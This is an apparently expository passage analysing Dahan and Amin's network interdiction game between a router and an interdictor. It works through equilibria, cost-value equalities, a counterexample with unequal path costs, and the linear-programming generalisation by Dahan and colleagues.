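Dahan and Amin assume that some cheapest maximum flow uses only paths that cost alpha, the lowest cost per unit, so that Tmin equals alpha × Fmax. If one cheapest maximum flow has this property, they all do, since a flow with any unit on a more expensive path would cost more than alpha × Fmax. On every network, with or without the assumption, a flow of value F satisfies

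T ≥ alpha × F,

because no unit can travel for less than alpha.

The five-link network, where alpha is 3, satisfies the assumption, as does any network in which all paths cost the same. If the assumption fails, strategies based on a maximum flow and a minimum cut may not form an equilibrium.

The model can handle several origins and destinations, provided that goods from any origin may go to any destination. One adds an artificial origin, with a free link of unlimited capacity to each real origin, and an artificial destination, with a similar link from each real destination. The interdictor never blocks the added links, because the cost of doing so would also be unlimited.

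### Three regimes

The outcome depends on whether p1 exceeds alpha and whether p2 exceeds 1. The last row of the table describes the simplest of several equilibria.

| Values | Router | Interdictor | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 < alpha | Sends nothing | Does not attack | 0, 0 |
| p1 > alpha, p2 < 1 | Sends a cheapest maximum flow | Does not attack | (p1 − alpha)Fmax, 0 |
| p1 > alpha, p2 > 1 | Sends a cheapest maximum flow with probability 1/p2, otherwise nothing | Blocks a minimum cut with probability 1 − alpha/p1, otherwise nothing | 0, 0 |

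When p1 is below alpha, transport costs more than the goods are worth on arrival. Since E cannot exceed F and T is at least alpha × F, the router's payoff is at most (p1 − alpha)F, which is negative for any positive flow. The router therefore sends nothing, whatever the interdictor does. An attack would then cost the interdictor money and stop nothing, so the only equilibrium has no flow and no attack.

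The case of p2 below 1 rests on a comparison between lost flow and attack cost. Every lost unit was due to cross at least one blocked link, and no link carries more than its capacity. Hence

F − E ≤ C

for every flow and every attack. If each lost unit is worth less than 1 to the interdictor, any attack costs more than it gains, even against a full network. The interdictor never attacks, and the router's payoff is p1F − T, which is at most (p1 − alpha)Fmax. A cheapest maximum flow attains this bound. With p1 = 5, the router in the example earns 2 on each of 3 units, or 6 in total.

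When p1 is above alpha and p2 is above 1, the interdictor has to be unpredictable. A router who knew which links were blocked would send nothing across them, to avoid paying to transport goods that cannot arrive. The interdictor would then be paying for blocks that stop nothing, and would do better to drop them. The only predictable strategy left is not to attack, but the router would then send a maximum flow, and the interdictor could gain (p2 − 1)Fmax by blocking a minimum cut.

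### Checking the simple equilibrium

In the last row of the table, the router faces an interdictor who blocks every link of a minimum cut with probability 1 − alpha/p1 and otherwise blocks nothing. Every path crosses the cut, so each unit arrives with probability alpha/p1, whichever path it takes. Its expected worth is

p1 × alpha/p1 = alpha,

and it costs at least alpha to transport. No flow can therefore earn more than zero on average. A cheapest maximum flow earns zero, as does sending nothing, so the router is content to choose between them at random.

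The interdictor faces a router who sends a cheapest maximum flow with probability 1/p2. Let L be the amount that an attack destroys if the router sends this flow. The attack's expected payoff is

p2 × (1/p2) × L − C = L − C,

which cannot be positive, because the lost flow never exceeds the attack cost. Doing nothing gives zero. Blocking the minimum cut destroys the whole flow, Fmax, at a cost equal to the cut's capacity. By the max-flow min-cut theorem these two amounts are equal, so this attack also gives zero. If the cheapest cut cost more than the largest flow, blocking it would lose money and the interdictor would not be willing to do it.

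With p1 = 5 and p2 = 2, the router sends the maximum flow with probability 0.5 and the interdictor blocks the minimum cut with probability 0.4. The interdictor's expected payoffs from some possible attacks are as follows.

| Links blocked | Attack cost | Loss if the maximum flow is sent | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a→t | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b→t | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| a→t and b→t | 3 | 3 | 0 |
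| a→b | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| s→b | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| s→a | 3 | 1 | −2 |

Blocking s→a is a poor choice because the interdictor pays for 3 units of capacity to stop 1 unit of flow. Blocking only part of the minimum cut does as well as blocking all of it, so there can be other equilibria in which the interdictor spreads smaller attacks over the cut. Each unit the router sends along s-a-b-t is worth 3 in expectation and costs 4, so the router loses an average of 1 per unit.

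The players randomize independently, so a shipment meets an attack with probability 0.2 and gets through with probability 0.3. The router's expected payoff is 0.2 × (−9) + 0.3 × 6 = 0. The interdictor gains 3 when an attack meets a shipment and loses 3 when it hits an empty network. Each happens with probability 0.2, so the interdictor's expected payoff is also zero.

Each player can guarantee a payoff of zero only by doing nothing. A router who sends anything might lose all of it, and an interdictor who attacks might attack an empty network. But it is not an equilibrium for both to do nothing, because a router who expected no attack would start sending. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, two strategies with the best guarantees always form an equilibrium.

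Only the interdictor must randomise in this regime, although Dahan and Amin write that both players must. The router can always send a fraction 1/p2 of the maximum flow instead of sending all of it with probability 1/p2, by the averaging argument in the 2018 paper. In the example, the router sends 0.5 units on s-a-t and 1 unit on s-b-t every time. Blocking a→t then destroys 0.5 units, which is worth 1 to the interdictor but also costs 1, so the interdictor still has nothing to gain.

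### What changes the probabilities

Each player chooses probabilities that leave the opponent with no profitable reply, so those probabilities depend on the opponent's stakes. If the value of lost flow to the interdictor, p2, rises from 2 to 4, the router sends the maximum flow a quarter of the time instead of half, and the probability of an attack stays at 0.4. If the value of effective flow to the router, p1, rises from 5 to 10, the probability of an attack rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the router still sends the maximum flow half the time.

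In the example, the router's payoff is 6 for any p2 below 1 and zero for any p2 above 1. Dahan and Amin prove that both players get zero in every equilibrium of the latter regime, where attacks are random. At p2 = 1, the interdictor neither gains nor loses by blocking the minimum cut against a router who always sends the maximum flow. The router's equilibrium payoff can then be anything from 0 to 6, depending on how often the interdictor attacks.

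Making links more expensive to attack therefore benefits the router only if it brings p2 below 1. If p2 is 4, doubling the attack cost lowers it to 2, and the router can send twice as much on average. But the expected value of each unit sent still equals its transport cost, so the router is no better off. If p2 is 1.6, doubling the attack cost lowers it to 0.8, which ends the attacks and raises the router's payoff from 0 to 6.

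### Two related games

On a network with a single link, the game is the familiar one between a ticket inspector and a passenger. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and the fine for travelling without one is 5. Compared with buying a ticket, dodging the fare saves the passenger 2 if nobody checks and costs an extra 3 if an inspector does. These are the payoffs of a router with p1 = 5 and alpha = 3 who sends 1 unit along the link. A check costs the inspector 1, and catching a fare dodger is worth 2.

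In equilibrium, the inspector checks with probability 0.4, which makes the expected fine equal to the price of a ticket. The passenger dodges with probability 0.5, which makes the expected value of a check equal to its cost. Raising the fine to 10 halves the frequency of checks but does not change the frequency of dodging, because the inspector's payoffs stay the same. In the simple equilibrium on a larger network, the players treat the minimum cut as a single link of capacity Fmax, so the same probabilities apply.

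Hong and Wooders (2010), in *Strategic Network Interdiction*, also studied a simultaneous game between an operator who sends a flow and an interdictor who blocks links, and their results also use a maximum flow and a minimum cut. According to Dahan and Amin, the main difference is that Hong and Wooders's operator benefits when the attack costs the interdictor more. This assumption might suit a war in which each side wants to exhaust the other, but a pipeline company gains nothing directly from a saboteur's expenses.

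In Dahan and Amin's game, the attack cost appears on the router's side only in W, which is used to find equilibria. In the example, the expected value of W at equilibrium is 0.6, so a router whose payoff was W would earn 0.6 instead of zero.

### Later versions of the game

Dahan and Amin presented the game in 2015 at the Allerton Conference on Communication, Control, and Computing, omitting several proofs. Dahan's 2016 MIT master's thesis, *Network security and min-cost max-flow problem*, extended it to players with limited budgets, as did *Security Games in Network Flow Problems*, a longer paper that Dahan and Amin submitted to *Mathematics of Operations Research* the same year. The preprint server arXiv lists the latest version of that paper, dated January 2019, as withdrawn. The short argument above verifies the simple equilibrium without relying on the withdrawn text.

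The 2018 paper by Dahan and colleagues covers most of the same results in a more general form. It lets each link have its own attack cost, unrelated to its capacity, and drops the assumption about the cheapest paths. However, it requires a network without directed loops. On such networks, all three regimes follow from its main theorem when each attack cost equals the link's capacity. The theorem describes every equilibrium and gives both players' payoffs, and a corollary gives their expected spending and the expected effective and lost flow. The paper does not cover players with limited budgets.

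## Why every equilibrium gives the same payoffs

When p1 exceeds alpha and p2 exceeds 1, the routing game has infinitely many equilibria. In the simple equilibrium for the five-link network with p1 = 5 and p2 = 2, the interdictor blocks a→t and b→t together with probability 0.4. The interdictor could instead block a→t alone with probability 0.4, block b→t alone with probability 0.4, and do nothing with probability 0.2. A unit on any path still gets through with probability 0.6, so the router has no reason to change strategy. The router can also send half of the cheapest maximum flow every time instead of all of it half the time.

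These strategies differ but have the same average attack cost. Blocking the two links together costs 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and blocking them separately costs 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2. Dahan and Amin prove that all equilibria in this regime give both players a payoff of zero and have the same expected transport cost, attack cost, effective flow and lost flow.

The equivalence with a zero-sum game is not enough to prove this, because it fixes only the expected value of W. Since W is the router's payoff divided by p1 plus the attack cost divided by p2, the router's payoff is

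p1W − (p1/p2)C.

Two equilibria with the same W but different attack costs would therefore give the router different payoffs. This is why the router's payoff is not unique at p2 = 1, where W in the example is 1.2 in every equilibrium but the expected attack cost can be anything from 0 to 1.2. For p2 above 1, the proof has to show that only one attack cost is possible.

### When an attack destroys as much as it costs

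The proof relies on the same inequality that rules out attacks when p2 is below 1: lost flow never exceeds attack cost. It combines two comparisons:

capacity of the blocked links ≥ flow due to cross them ≥ lost flow.

The cost of an attack equals the flow it stops if every blocked link is filled to capacity and no unit of flow would have crossed more than one of them. Both conditions hold when the flow is a maximum flow and the blocked links all belong to a minimum cut, because a maximum flow fills every link of the cut and never crosses back over it.

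The inequality also implies that if the router sends a minimum-cost maximum flow and the interdictor spends C on average, at least Fmax − C arrives on average, however the interdictor distributes the attacks.

### Only one attack cost is possible

Take any equilibrium, and let F, E, T and C now stand for the expected flow sent, effective flow, transport cost and attack cost. Let u be the router's expected payoff and v the interdictor's:

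u = p1E − T

v = p2(F − E) − C.

Neither payoff is negative, because each player can do nothing and get zero. Let h be 1 − alpha/p1, the probability of an attack in the simple equilibrium, and let K be the capacity of a minimum cut. K equals Fmax by the max-flow min-cut theorem, but separate symbols show where the proof uses it.

Dahan and Amin compare each player's equilibrium payoff with the payoff from switching to the simple strategy. An interdictor who switches to blocking a minimum cut with probability h destroys a fraction h of whatever the router sends, at an average cost of hK. No player can gain by abandoning an equilibrium strategy, so

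v ≥ h(p2F − K).

This lower bound on the interdictor's payoff gives an upper bound on the router's. Dividing u by p1, dividing v by p2 and adding the results eliminates the effective flow:

u/p1 + v/p2 = F − T/p1 − C/p2.

Transport costs at least alpha per unit, so the right-hand side is at most hF − C/p2. Subtracting the lower bound on v/p2, which is hF − hK/p2, and multiplying by p1 gives

u ≤ (p1/p2)(hK − C).

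Since u is not negative, C is at most hK. In the example, the interdictor spends at most 1.2 on average.

Now let the router switch to sending a cheapest maximum flow with probability r, and otherwise nothing. Each shipment costs alpha × Fmax to transport, and at least Fmax − C of it arrives on average. Hence

u ≥ r[p1(Fmax − C) − alpha × Fmax] = r × p1(hFmax − C).

In the simple equilibrium, r is 1/p2, and the lower bound becomes (p1/p2)(hFmax − C). By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the value K of the minimum cut equals the maximum flow Fmax, so the upper and lower bounds on u coincide.

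The proof so far determines u for each value of C, but C could still be anything up to hFmax. Because p2 is above 1, the router can raise its probability r slightly above 1/p2. If C were less than hFmax, this would earn the router more than u, which is impossible in an equilibrium, so C must equal hFmax.

Suppose, for example, that the interdictor in the five-link network spent only 1 on average in equilibrium. The router's payoff would be 2.5 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.5. But the router could earn at least 0.6 × 5 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.6 by sending the maximum flow with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, so this cannot be an equilibrium. The same reasoning excludes any other attack cost below 1.2. C therefore equals hFmax, and the router's payoff is zero.

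This step fails when p2 = 1, because the router in the simple equilibrium then sends the maximum flow every time and cannot send it more often.

### Only one amount of flow is possible

The argument for the interdictor has the same form. With u = 0 and C = hFmax, the equation that links the two payoffs becomes

v/p2 = F − T/p1 − hFmax/p2,

and since T is at least alpha × F, it follows that

v ≤ h(p2F − Fmax).

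When the interdictor switched to the simple strategy, the same expression was a lower bound on v, so v equals h(p2F − Fmax). Since v is not negative, F must be at least Fmax/p2.

The interdictor could also block the minimum cut with a probability slightly above h. If p2F were greater than Fmax, each such attack would yield a net gain, so this strategy would earn more than v. Therefore F = Fmax/p2, and the interdictor's payoff is zero too. If the router in the example sent 1.6 units on average instead of 1.5, each attack on the minimum cut would gain 2 × 1.6 − 3 = 0.2, so the interdictor would block the cut every time and the router would then stop sending.

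The two payoffs determine the remaining amounts. Since v is zero, the value of the lost flow must equal the cost of the attacks, and since u is zero, the value of the effective flow must equal the cost of transport.

| Expected amount | Formula | With p1 = 5, p2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow sent | Fmax/p2 | 1.5 |
| Transport cost | Tmin/p2 | 4.5 |
| Attack cost | Fmax − Tmin/p1 | 1.2 |
| Effective flow | Tmin/(p1p2) | 0.9 |
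| Lost flow | (Fmax − Tmin/p1)/p2 | 0.6 |

The 0.9 units that arrive are worth 5 each to the router, for a total of 4.5, which equals the cost of transport. The 0.6 units that are lost are worth 2 each to the interdictor, for a total of 1.2, which equals the cost of the attacks. These are the cost-value equalities, in which each player's expected spending equals the expected value it yields.

Dahan and Amin use the term "yield" for the ratio of effective flow to flow sent. It equals alpha/p1, or 0.6 in the example, and does not depend on the size of the network or the interdictor's valuation.

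### The payoff and the minimum cut

It would be easy to conclude from these formulas that the defender's payoff is proportional to the capacity of a minimum cut. That is true of the value of the equivalent zero-sum game, which is

K(1 − alpha/p1)/p2,

or 3 × 0.4/2 = 0.6 in the example. But the defender in Dahan and Amin's game is the router, whose actual payoff is zero.

The difference comes from the attack cost, which counts for the router only in W. In the example, the three terms of W are

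E − T/p1 + C/p2 = 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.6.

The first two terms cancel in every equilibrium because the value of the effective flow equals the transport cost. The remaining term, C/p2, equals the expected lost flow by the interdictor's cost-value equality. The value of the zero-sum game therefore measures the expected amount of flow the interdictor destroys, not how much the router earns.

If every capacity in the network doubles, the value of the zero-sum game rises from 0.6 to 1.2. The router sends twice as much and the interdictor spends twice as much, but both still get zero. The router gains from a larger network only if attacks are unprofitable. When p2 is below 1, its payoff is (p1 − alpha) times the capacity of a minimum cut, so doubling the capacities raises it from 6 to 12.

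### Why less arrives when deliveries are worth more

The table below changes one feature of the example at a time. Both payoffs are zero in every row.

| Change | Sent | Arrives | Lost | Transport cost | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| p1 rises from 5 to 10 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| p2 rises from 2 to 4 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 2.25 | 1.2 |
| Alpha rises from 3 to 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.6 |
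| All capacities double | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 9 | 2.4 |

When the router values each delivered unit twice as much, half as many units arrive. Dahan and Amin call this surprising, since one might expect a router with more valuable goods to deliver more of them. The result follows from the router's cost-value equality, which requires the total value of its deliveries to equal its spending on transport. That spending is Tmin/p2, which does not depend on p1, so if each unit is worth twice as much, half as many must be delivered.

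More frequent attacks bring this about. The router sends the same amount as before, but more of it meets a blocked link.

When p1 rises, the increase in lost flow comes entirely from additional attacks. Dahan and Amin attribute it partly to the router sending more flow, but this contradicts their own theorem, in which the expected flow sent is Fmax/p2 whatever the value of p1.

Higher transport costs have the opposite effect. Suppose the origin adds a fee of 1 on every unit that leaves s, which raises alpha from 3 to 4. The margin on a successful delivery shrinks from 2 to 1, so a smaller risk of attack is enough to cancel it. The interdictor attacks half as often, and expected deliveries rise from 0.9 to 1.2. The router gains nothing, because the extra deliveries only cover the extra transport costs.

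Deliveries are therefore highest when the goods are barely worth sending. As p1 falls towards 3 in the original example, the attacks die out and expected deliveries approach 1.5. Once p1 drops below 3, the router sends nothing, so deliveries fall to zero.

When p2 rises, the attack cost stays at 1.2. An interdictor who values destruction more does not spend more on it, because the router responds by sending less flow. The lost flow falls from 0.6 to 0.3 units, and each unit is worth twice as much to the interdictor as before.

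Lost flow falls when the interdictor becomes more eager to cause damage and rises when the router's goods become more valuable, so an observer who judged the threat by the amount destroyed would misread it.

### Which paths the router uses

The expected transport cost at equilibrium is alpha times the expected flow sent. No unit can be sent for less than alpha, so each one costs exactly alpha to send. The router therefore uses only the cheapest paths, and in the example it sends nothing along s-a-b-t, which costs 4.

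The averages on individual links are also partly fixed. Let x(e) be the average flow that the router sends towards link e, and c(e) the link's capacity. An interdictor who blocks only this link earns p2x(e) − c(e), which cannot be positive in an equilibrium. So

x(e) ≤ c(e)/p2 for every link e.

Over the links of a minimum cut, the right-hand sides of these inequalities add up to Fmax/p2. The left-hand sides add up to at least that much, since all the flow has to cross the cut. Each inequality must therefore be an equality, so in every equilibrium the average flow due to cross each link of a minimum cut is the link's capacity divided by p2. In the example, this is 0.5 on a→t and 1 on b→t.

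Together, these conditions imply that a router's strategy is an equilibrium strategy exactly when its average flow, multiplied by p2, is a cheapest maximum flow. In equilibrium, the multiplied flow respects the capacities, has value Fmax and uses only the cheapest paths. The five-link network has only one cheapest maximum flow, so the router must send an average of 0.5 units on s-a-t and 1 unit on s-b-t, but it can choose how much the actual shipments vary around these averages.

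### Which links the interdictor attacks

Because equilibria are interchangeable, any attack that the interdictor uses in any equilibrium is also a best reply to the router's simple strategy. Against that strategy, an attack can at best break even, and it does so only if its cost equals the amount of a cheapest maximum flow that it would destroy.

So no equilibrium attack costs more than Fmax. Every link an equilibrium attack blocks must be full in every minimum-cost maximum flow, and no such flow may send a unit across two of the blocked links. In the five-link network, only a→t and b→t are full, which leaves four of the 32 possible sets of links: neither link, either one alone, or both.

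If the interdictor attacks only the links of one minimum cut, as must happen in this network, each of those links has the same probability h of being out of service, whatever its capacity. Each link carries flow from some cheapest path, which would be profitable if the link's probability were below h. Since every link's probability is therefore at least h, the average attack cost is at least hFmax. It is exactly hFmax, so no link's probability can exceed h. The interdictor therefore blocks a→t and b→t equally often, although b→t has twice the capacity. In the hidden-route game, by contrast, an inspector visits the links of a minimum cut in proportion to their capacities.

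The expected amounts also limit how often the players can choose extreme actions. The router in the example sends 1.5 units on average and never more than 3, so it sends nothing at most half the time and a maximum flow at most half the time. The interdictor spends 1.2 on average and never more than 3 on one attack, so it attacks at least 40 per cent of the time and blocks the whole cut at most 40 per cent of the time. Dahan and Amin give these limits for the general game. The simple equilibrium reaches all four limits, so no other equilibrium has the players choosing extreme actions more often.

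### An attack outside the minimum cut

The interdictor may attack a link that belongs to no minimum cut. Suppose that the capacity of s→b is 2 instead of 3, and that p1 is 3.5. The only minimum cut is still {a→t, b→t}, and the cheapest maximum flow still sends 1 unit along s-a-t and 2 along s-b-t. This flow now also fills s→b.

Suppose the interdictor blocks s→b and a→t together with probability 1 − 3/3.5 = 1/7, and otherwise does nothing. The attack costs 3 and stops all 3 units of the cheapest maximum flow. It does not separate s from t, because s-a-b-t remains open, but the router would lose money on that path, where transport costs 4 per unit and the goods are worth only 3.5. A unit on either of the other paths arrives with probability 6/7, so its expected worth is 3, which equals its transport cost. The router therefore cannot earn more than zero, and this attack plan forms an equilibrium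 with the simple routing strategy.

With p1 = 5, the same kind of plan would leave a profit of 1 on every unit sent along s-a-b-t. The interdictor can still include s→b in some attacks, for example by blocking {a→t, b→t} with probability 0.2 and {a→t, s→b} with probability 0.2. A unit sent along s-a-b-t then arrives with probability 0.8, so it is worth 4 on average, which only covers its cost.

The example also shows why the condition on attacked links refers only to the cheapest maximum flows. Sending 1 unit along each of the three paths is a maximum flow that leaves s→b half empty. But it costs 10 instead of 9, so the router never uses it, and the spare capacity on s→b does not protect the link from attack.

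For networks without directed loops, Dahan and colleagues determine exactly which links the interdictor attacks in at least one equilibrium. In this game, their result implies that every link that is full in all cheapest maximum flows is a target in some equilibrium. An operator who checked only the minimum cuts for critical links would overlook targets such as s→b.

### Equilibrium play and guaranteed payoffs

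An equilibrium strategy in this game sets the lowest possible limit on the opponent's payoff. No attack earns more than zero against the router's equilibrium strategy, and no flow earns more than zero against the interdictor's. No strategy could set a lower limit, because the opponent can always earn zero by doing nothing.

The converse is false, as Dahan and Amin note, because a strategy can impose this limit without belonging to any equilibrium. An interdictor who always blocks the minimum cut holds the router's payoff to zero, but this is not an equilibrium strategy because the average attack cost in the example would be 3 instead of 1.2. The same is true of a router who never sends anything, which holds the interdictor's payoff to zero but makes the average flow 0 instead of 1.5.

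What an equilibrium strategy guarantees to the player who uses it is weaker. The router can be sure that W will be at least 0.6, whatever the interdictor does. In terms of the router's own payoff, this means

u ≥ (p1/p2)(hFmax − C) = 2.5(1.2 − C),

where C is what the interdictor actually spends on average. The router can therefore lose money only if the interdictor spends more than 1.2. If the interdictor always blocks the minimum cut, the router loses 4.5 on average, its entire spending on transport.

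The interdictor still breaks even despite such overspending, because blocking the cut every time destroys an average of 1.5 units worth 2 each and costs 3. A router who stops sending also still gets zero, but an interdictor who keeps to the equilibrium strategy then loses 1.2 on average. Each player's zero payoff thus depends on how the opponent chooses among options that are equally good for the opponent.

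Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025), in *Learning in unprofitable games*, call a game unprofitable if equilibrium gives no player more than that player could guarantee anyway. The routing game fits this definition, since each player can secure zero by doing nothing. They write that equilibrium play in such games "has been notoriously difficult to justify". They analysed evolution and learning in a class of games with three strategies for each player. Neither the pure equilibrium nor the pure maximin strategy, the one with the best guarantee, was a stable resting point. Depending on the case, players moved towards the mixed equilibrium, moved away from it or circled around it. The routing game is not in this class, so these findings are a reason for caution but do not predict how it would be played.

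According to *Maximin vs Nash* (Seven, 2026), the game theorist John Harsanyi thought maximin strategies were more rational than equilibrium strategies in unprofitable games. In the routing game, players who followed Harsanyi's view would both do nothing. Each would get zero, as in equilibrium, but without the equilibrium spending of 4.5 on transport and 1.2 on attacks. This outcome would be hard to sustain, though, because it is not an equilibrium.

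## When routes differ in cost

The results for random attacks assume that some cheapest maximum flow uses only the cheapest paths. Dahan and Amin give a small network that violates this assumption. It has two intermediate nodes, 1 and 2, and five links of capacity 1: s→1, s→2, 1→2, 1→t and 2→t. Transporting a unit costs 5 on s-1-t, 5 on s-2-t and 3 on s-1-2-t. Blocking a link still costs its capacity, and p1 and p2 are both 6.

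The cheap path shares s→1 with one expensive path and 2→t with the other. Each unit sent along the cheap path therefore displaces one unit on each expensive path, so a maximum flow cannot use the cheap path. The only maximum flow sends 1 unit along s-1-t and 1 along s-2-t. Fmax is 2 and Tmin is 10, whereas alpha × Fmax is 6.

### Where the cut formula goes wrong

When routes differ in cost, no single probability of blocking a minimum cut makes every path break even. According to the earlier formula, the interdictor should block a minimum cut, such as {s→1, s→2}, with probability 1 − 3/6 = 1/2. A unit on s-1-t would then be worth 3 on average and cost 5, so the router would not send the maximum flow. If the interdictor lowers the probability to 1/6, the expensive paths break even, but a unit on s-1-2-t is worth 5 on average and costs 3, so the router profits from sending it.

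Dahan and Amin's equilibrium avoids this by having the interdictor attack along the low-cost path. The interdictor blocks either s→1, 1→2 or 2→t, each with probability 1/6, and blocks nothing with probability 1/2. The router sends 1 unit along s-1-2-t with probability 1/6 and otherwise sends nothing.

| Path | Probability of an attack on it | Expected worth of a unit | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
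| s-1-t | 1/6 | 5 | 5 |
| s-2-t | 1/6 | 5 | 5 |
| s-1-2-t | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |

The router cannot earn more than zero on any path. The interdictor faces an average flow of 1/6 on each link of the cheap path, so blocking one gains 6 × 1/6 = 1 and costs 1. Blocking a second link on the same path costs another 1 and stops no more flow, and the other two links carry no flow. Neither player can do better than zero, so this is an equilibrium.

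The payoffs are the same as under the old assumption, but the amounts behind them are not.

| Expected amount | Earlier formulas, with Fmax = 2 and Tmin = 10 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Flow sent | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Transport cost | 5/3 | 1/2 |
| Attack cost | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Effective flow | 5/18 | 1/12 |
| Lost flow | 1/18 | 1/12 |

The value of the equivalent zero-sum game is

E − T/p1 + C/p2 = 1/12 − 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/12.

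The formula based on the minimum cut, K(1 − alpha/p1)/p2, gives 1/6, twice the correct value. It wrongly assumes that both units of the maximum flow can travel at a cost of 3 each.

### Two programs that price every link

Dahan and colleagues repaired the theory in a 2018 paper, published in a journal in 2022, by replacing the maximum flow and minimum cut with a pair of linear programs that account for the cost of every path. In these programs, the cost of blocking link e, d(e), can also differ from its capacity, c(e).

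Let b(P) be the cost of transporting a unit along path P, and let

w(P) = 1 − b(P)/p1

be the path's net worth. This is the profit on a delivered unit as a fraction of p1. It is also the path's break-even risk: if the interdictor stops the path with probability w(P), a unit is worth exactly b(P) on average. In the counterexample, w is 1/6 for the expensive paths and 1/2 for the cheap one.

The flow program chooses an amount f(P) for each path, none of them negative, to maximise the sum of w(P)f(P). Every link e must satisfy two constraints:

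- flow on e ≤ c(e)
- flow on e ≤ d(e)/p2.

The capacity constraint is the usual one. The attack-cost constraint extends the earlier limit of c(e)/p2 to general attack costs. If the flow on a link exceeded this limit, the interdictor would gain by blocking that link alone. The router looks for the most valuable average flow that gives the interdictor no reason to attack any single link.

The dual program has two multipliers, or prices, for each link: z(e) for the capacity constraint and y(e) for the attack-cost constraint. It minimises the sum over all links of

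c(e)z(e) + d(e)y(e)/p2,

where no price is negative and the prices y(e) + z(e) along every path P add up to at least w(P).

In equilibrium, y(e) is the edge marginal, the total probability of all attacks in which the interdictor blocks e. The capacity price z(e) measures profit that the interdictor doesn't find worth destroying, and each unit of capacity on e earns the router p1z(e). The dual constraint requires the risk of attack and the capacity prices along a path to account together for all of its net worth, because otherwise the router would want to send more along that path.

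In the counterexample, d(e)/p2 is 1/6 on every link, far below the capacity of 1, so the capacity prices are zero. The dual minimises one sixth of the sum of the five edge marginals, subject to

- y(s1) + y(1t) ≥ 1/6
- y(s2) + y(2t) ≥ 1/6
- y(s1) + y(12) + y(2t) ≥ 1/2.

The constraint for the cheap path alone forces the sum to be at least 1/2, so the objective is at least 1/12. Setting y to 1/6 on each link of the cheap path attains this bound. In the flow program, sending 1/6 along the cheap path also gives 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The two objective values match, so both solutions are optimal, and together they describe Dahan and Amin's equilibrium.

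The router has only one choice of average flow, but the interdictor can use any edge marginals on the cheap path that add up to 1/2 and are at least 1/6 on both s→1 and 2→t. For example, the interdictor can block s→1 alone with probability 1/4 and 2→t alone with probability 1/4. These two links form a minimum cut, so cuts still matter, but the interdictor must not block both links at once. If the two attacks always happened together, the cheap path would stay open three quarters of the time, and each unit sent along it would earn 4.5 − 3 = 1.5.

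### A circulation instead of a list of paths

The flow program can be enormous when it has a variable for each path. An equivalent form needs only one variable for each link, plus one for an added return link from t to s with unlimited capacity. With this link, the flow becomes a circulation, meaning that the amount entering each node, including s and t, equals the amount leaving it. Each original link has a capacity equal to the smaller of c(e) and d(e)/p2, and a cost equal to its transport cost divided by p1. The return link has a cost of −1.

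A unit that follows path P and then the return link costs b(P)/p1 − 1, which is −w(P). In the counterexample, a unit sent around the cheap path costs −1/2 and a unit sent around an expensive one costs −1/6. The cheapest circulation is therefore the flow with the greatest total net worth. Finding a minimum-cost circulation is a standard problem with fast algorithms. For a network with 30 links, the circulation has only 31 variables, and there is no need to list the possible attacks.

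An appendix to the paper gives the compact programs in full, but it swaps the main text's names for the two kinds of dual variable. A reader who copied the programs without checking would mistake the dual variables on the capacity constraints for attack probabilities.

### The minimum cut as a special case

Suppose again that attack cost equals capacity and that some cheapest maximum flow uses only paths of cost alpha, with p1 above alpha. If p2 is above 1, the attack-cost constraint, c(e)/p2, is tighter than the capacity constraint on every link. Dividing the cheapest maximum flow by p2 satisfies it and gives the flow program a value of

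(1 − alpha/p1)Fmax/p2.

The dual solution assigns an edge marginal of 1 − alpha/p1 to each link of a minimum cut and zero to every other link. Every path crosses the cut, and no path has a net worth greater than 1 − alpha/p1, so the constraints hold. The objective is (1 − alpha/p1)K/p2, where K is the cut's capacity. K equals Fmax by the max-flow min-cut theorem, so both solutions are optimal.

If p2 is below 1, the capacity constraint is tighter. The same prices are then assigned to capacity instead of attacks, and the router earns (p1 − alpha)Fmax, as in the earlier analysis.

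Half of each argument survives when the cheapest maximum flow has to use expensive paths. That flow, divided by p2, is still allowed in the flow program, and the prices on the minimum cut are still allowed in the dual. For p2 above 1, the value of the zero-sum game therefore lies between

(Fmax − Tmin/p1)/p2 and (1 − alpha/p1)Fmax/p2.

In the counterexample these limits are 1/18 and 1/6, and the true value is 1/12. The gap between the limits depends only on how much Tmin exceeds alpha × Fmax, so an analyst can use a maximum flow calculation to tell whether the simple formula is badly wrong.

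The right answer can switch as the goods become more valuable. In the counterexample, a unit on the cheap path displaces two on the expensive paths, so the router prefers the cheap path when

p1 − 3 > 2(p1 − 5),

that is, when p1 is below 7. Above 7, the router gives up the cheap path altogether and sends an average of 1/p2 along each expensive path. The value then equals the lower of the two limits. If p1 is 10, for instance, the interdictor can block s→1 half the time and 2→t half the time, but both together at most 30 per cent of the time, because it must stop the cheap path with probability at least 0.7.

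Between 3 and 5, the expensive paths lose money even when nobody attacks. Dahan and Amin point out that removing them leaves a single path, and the old formula then applies with a maximum flow of 1. With the linear programs, these paths don't have to be removed first, because an optimal flow never uses a path with negative net worth.

### The theorem on all equilibria

Dahan and colleagues prove that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if there are optimal solutions of the two programs such that

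- the router's average flow on every path P is f(P);
- the interdictor blocks every link e with probability y(e);
- the interdictor stops every path P with probability at least w(P) minus the capacity prices z(e) along P.

The interdictor's payoff is always zero. The router's payoff is p1 times the sum of c(e)z(e) over all links.

These conditions are enough because they limit what each player can gain. After accounting for the risk of attack, the router earns at most p1 times the sum of the capacity prices along a path for each unit sent on it. Since no link carries more than its capacity, the router's total payoff cannot exceed p1 times the sum of c(e)z(e) over all links, and complementary slackness implies that the equilibrium flow attains this bound. An attack can destroy at most the flow due to cross the links it blocks. The attack-cost constraints limit that flow to the cost of the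 attack divided by p2, so the interdictor cannot make a profit.

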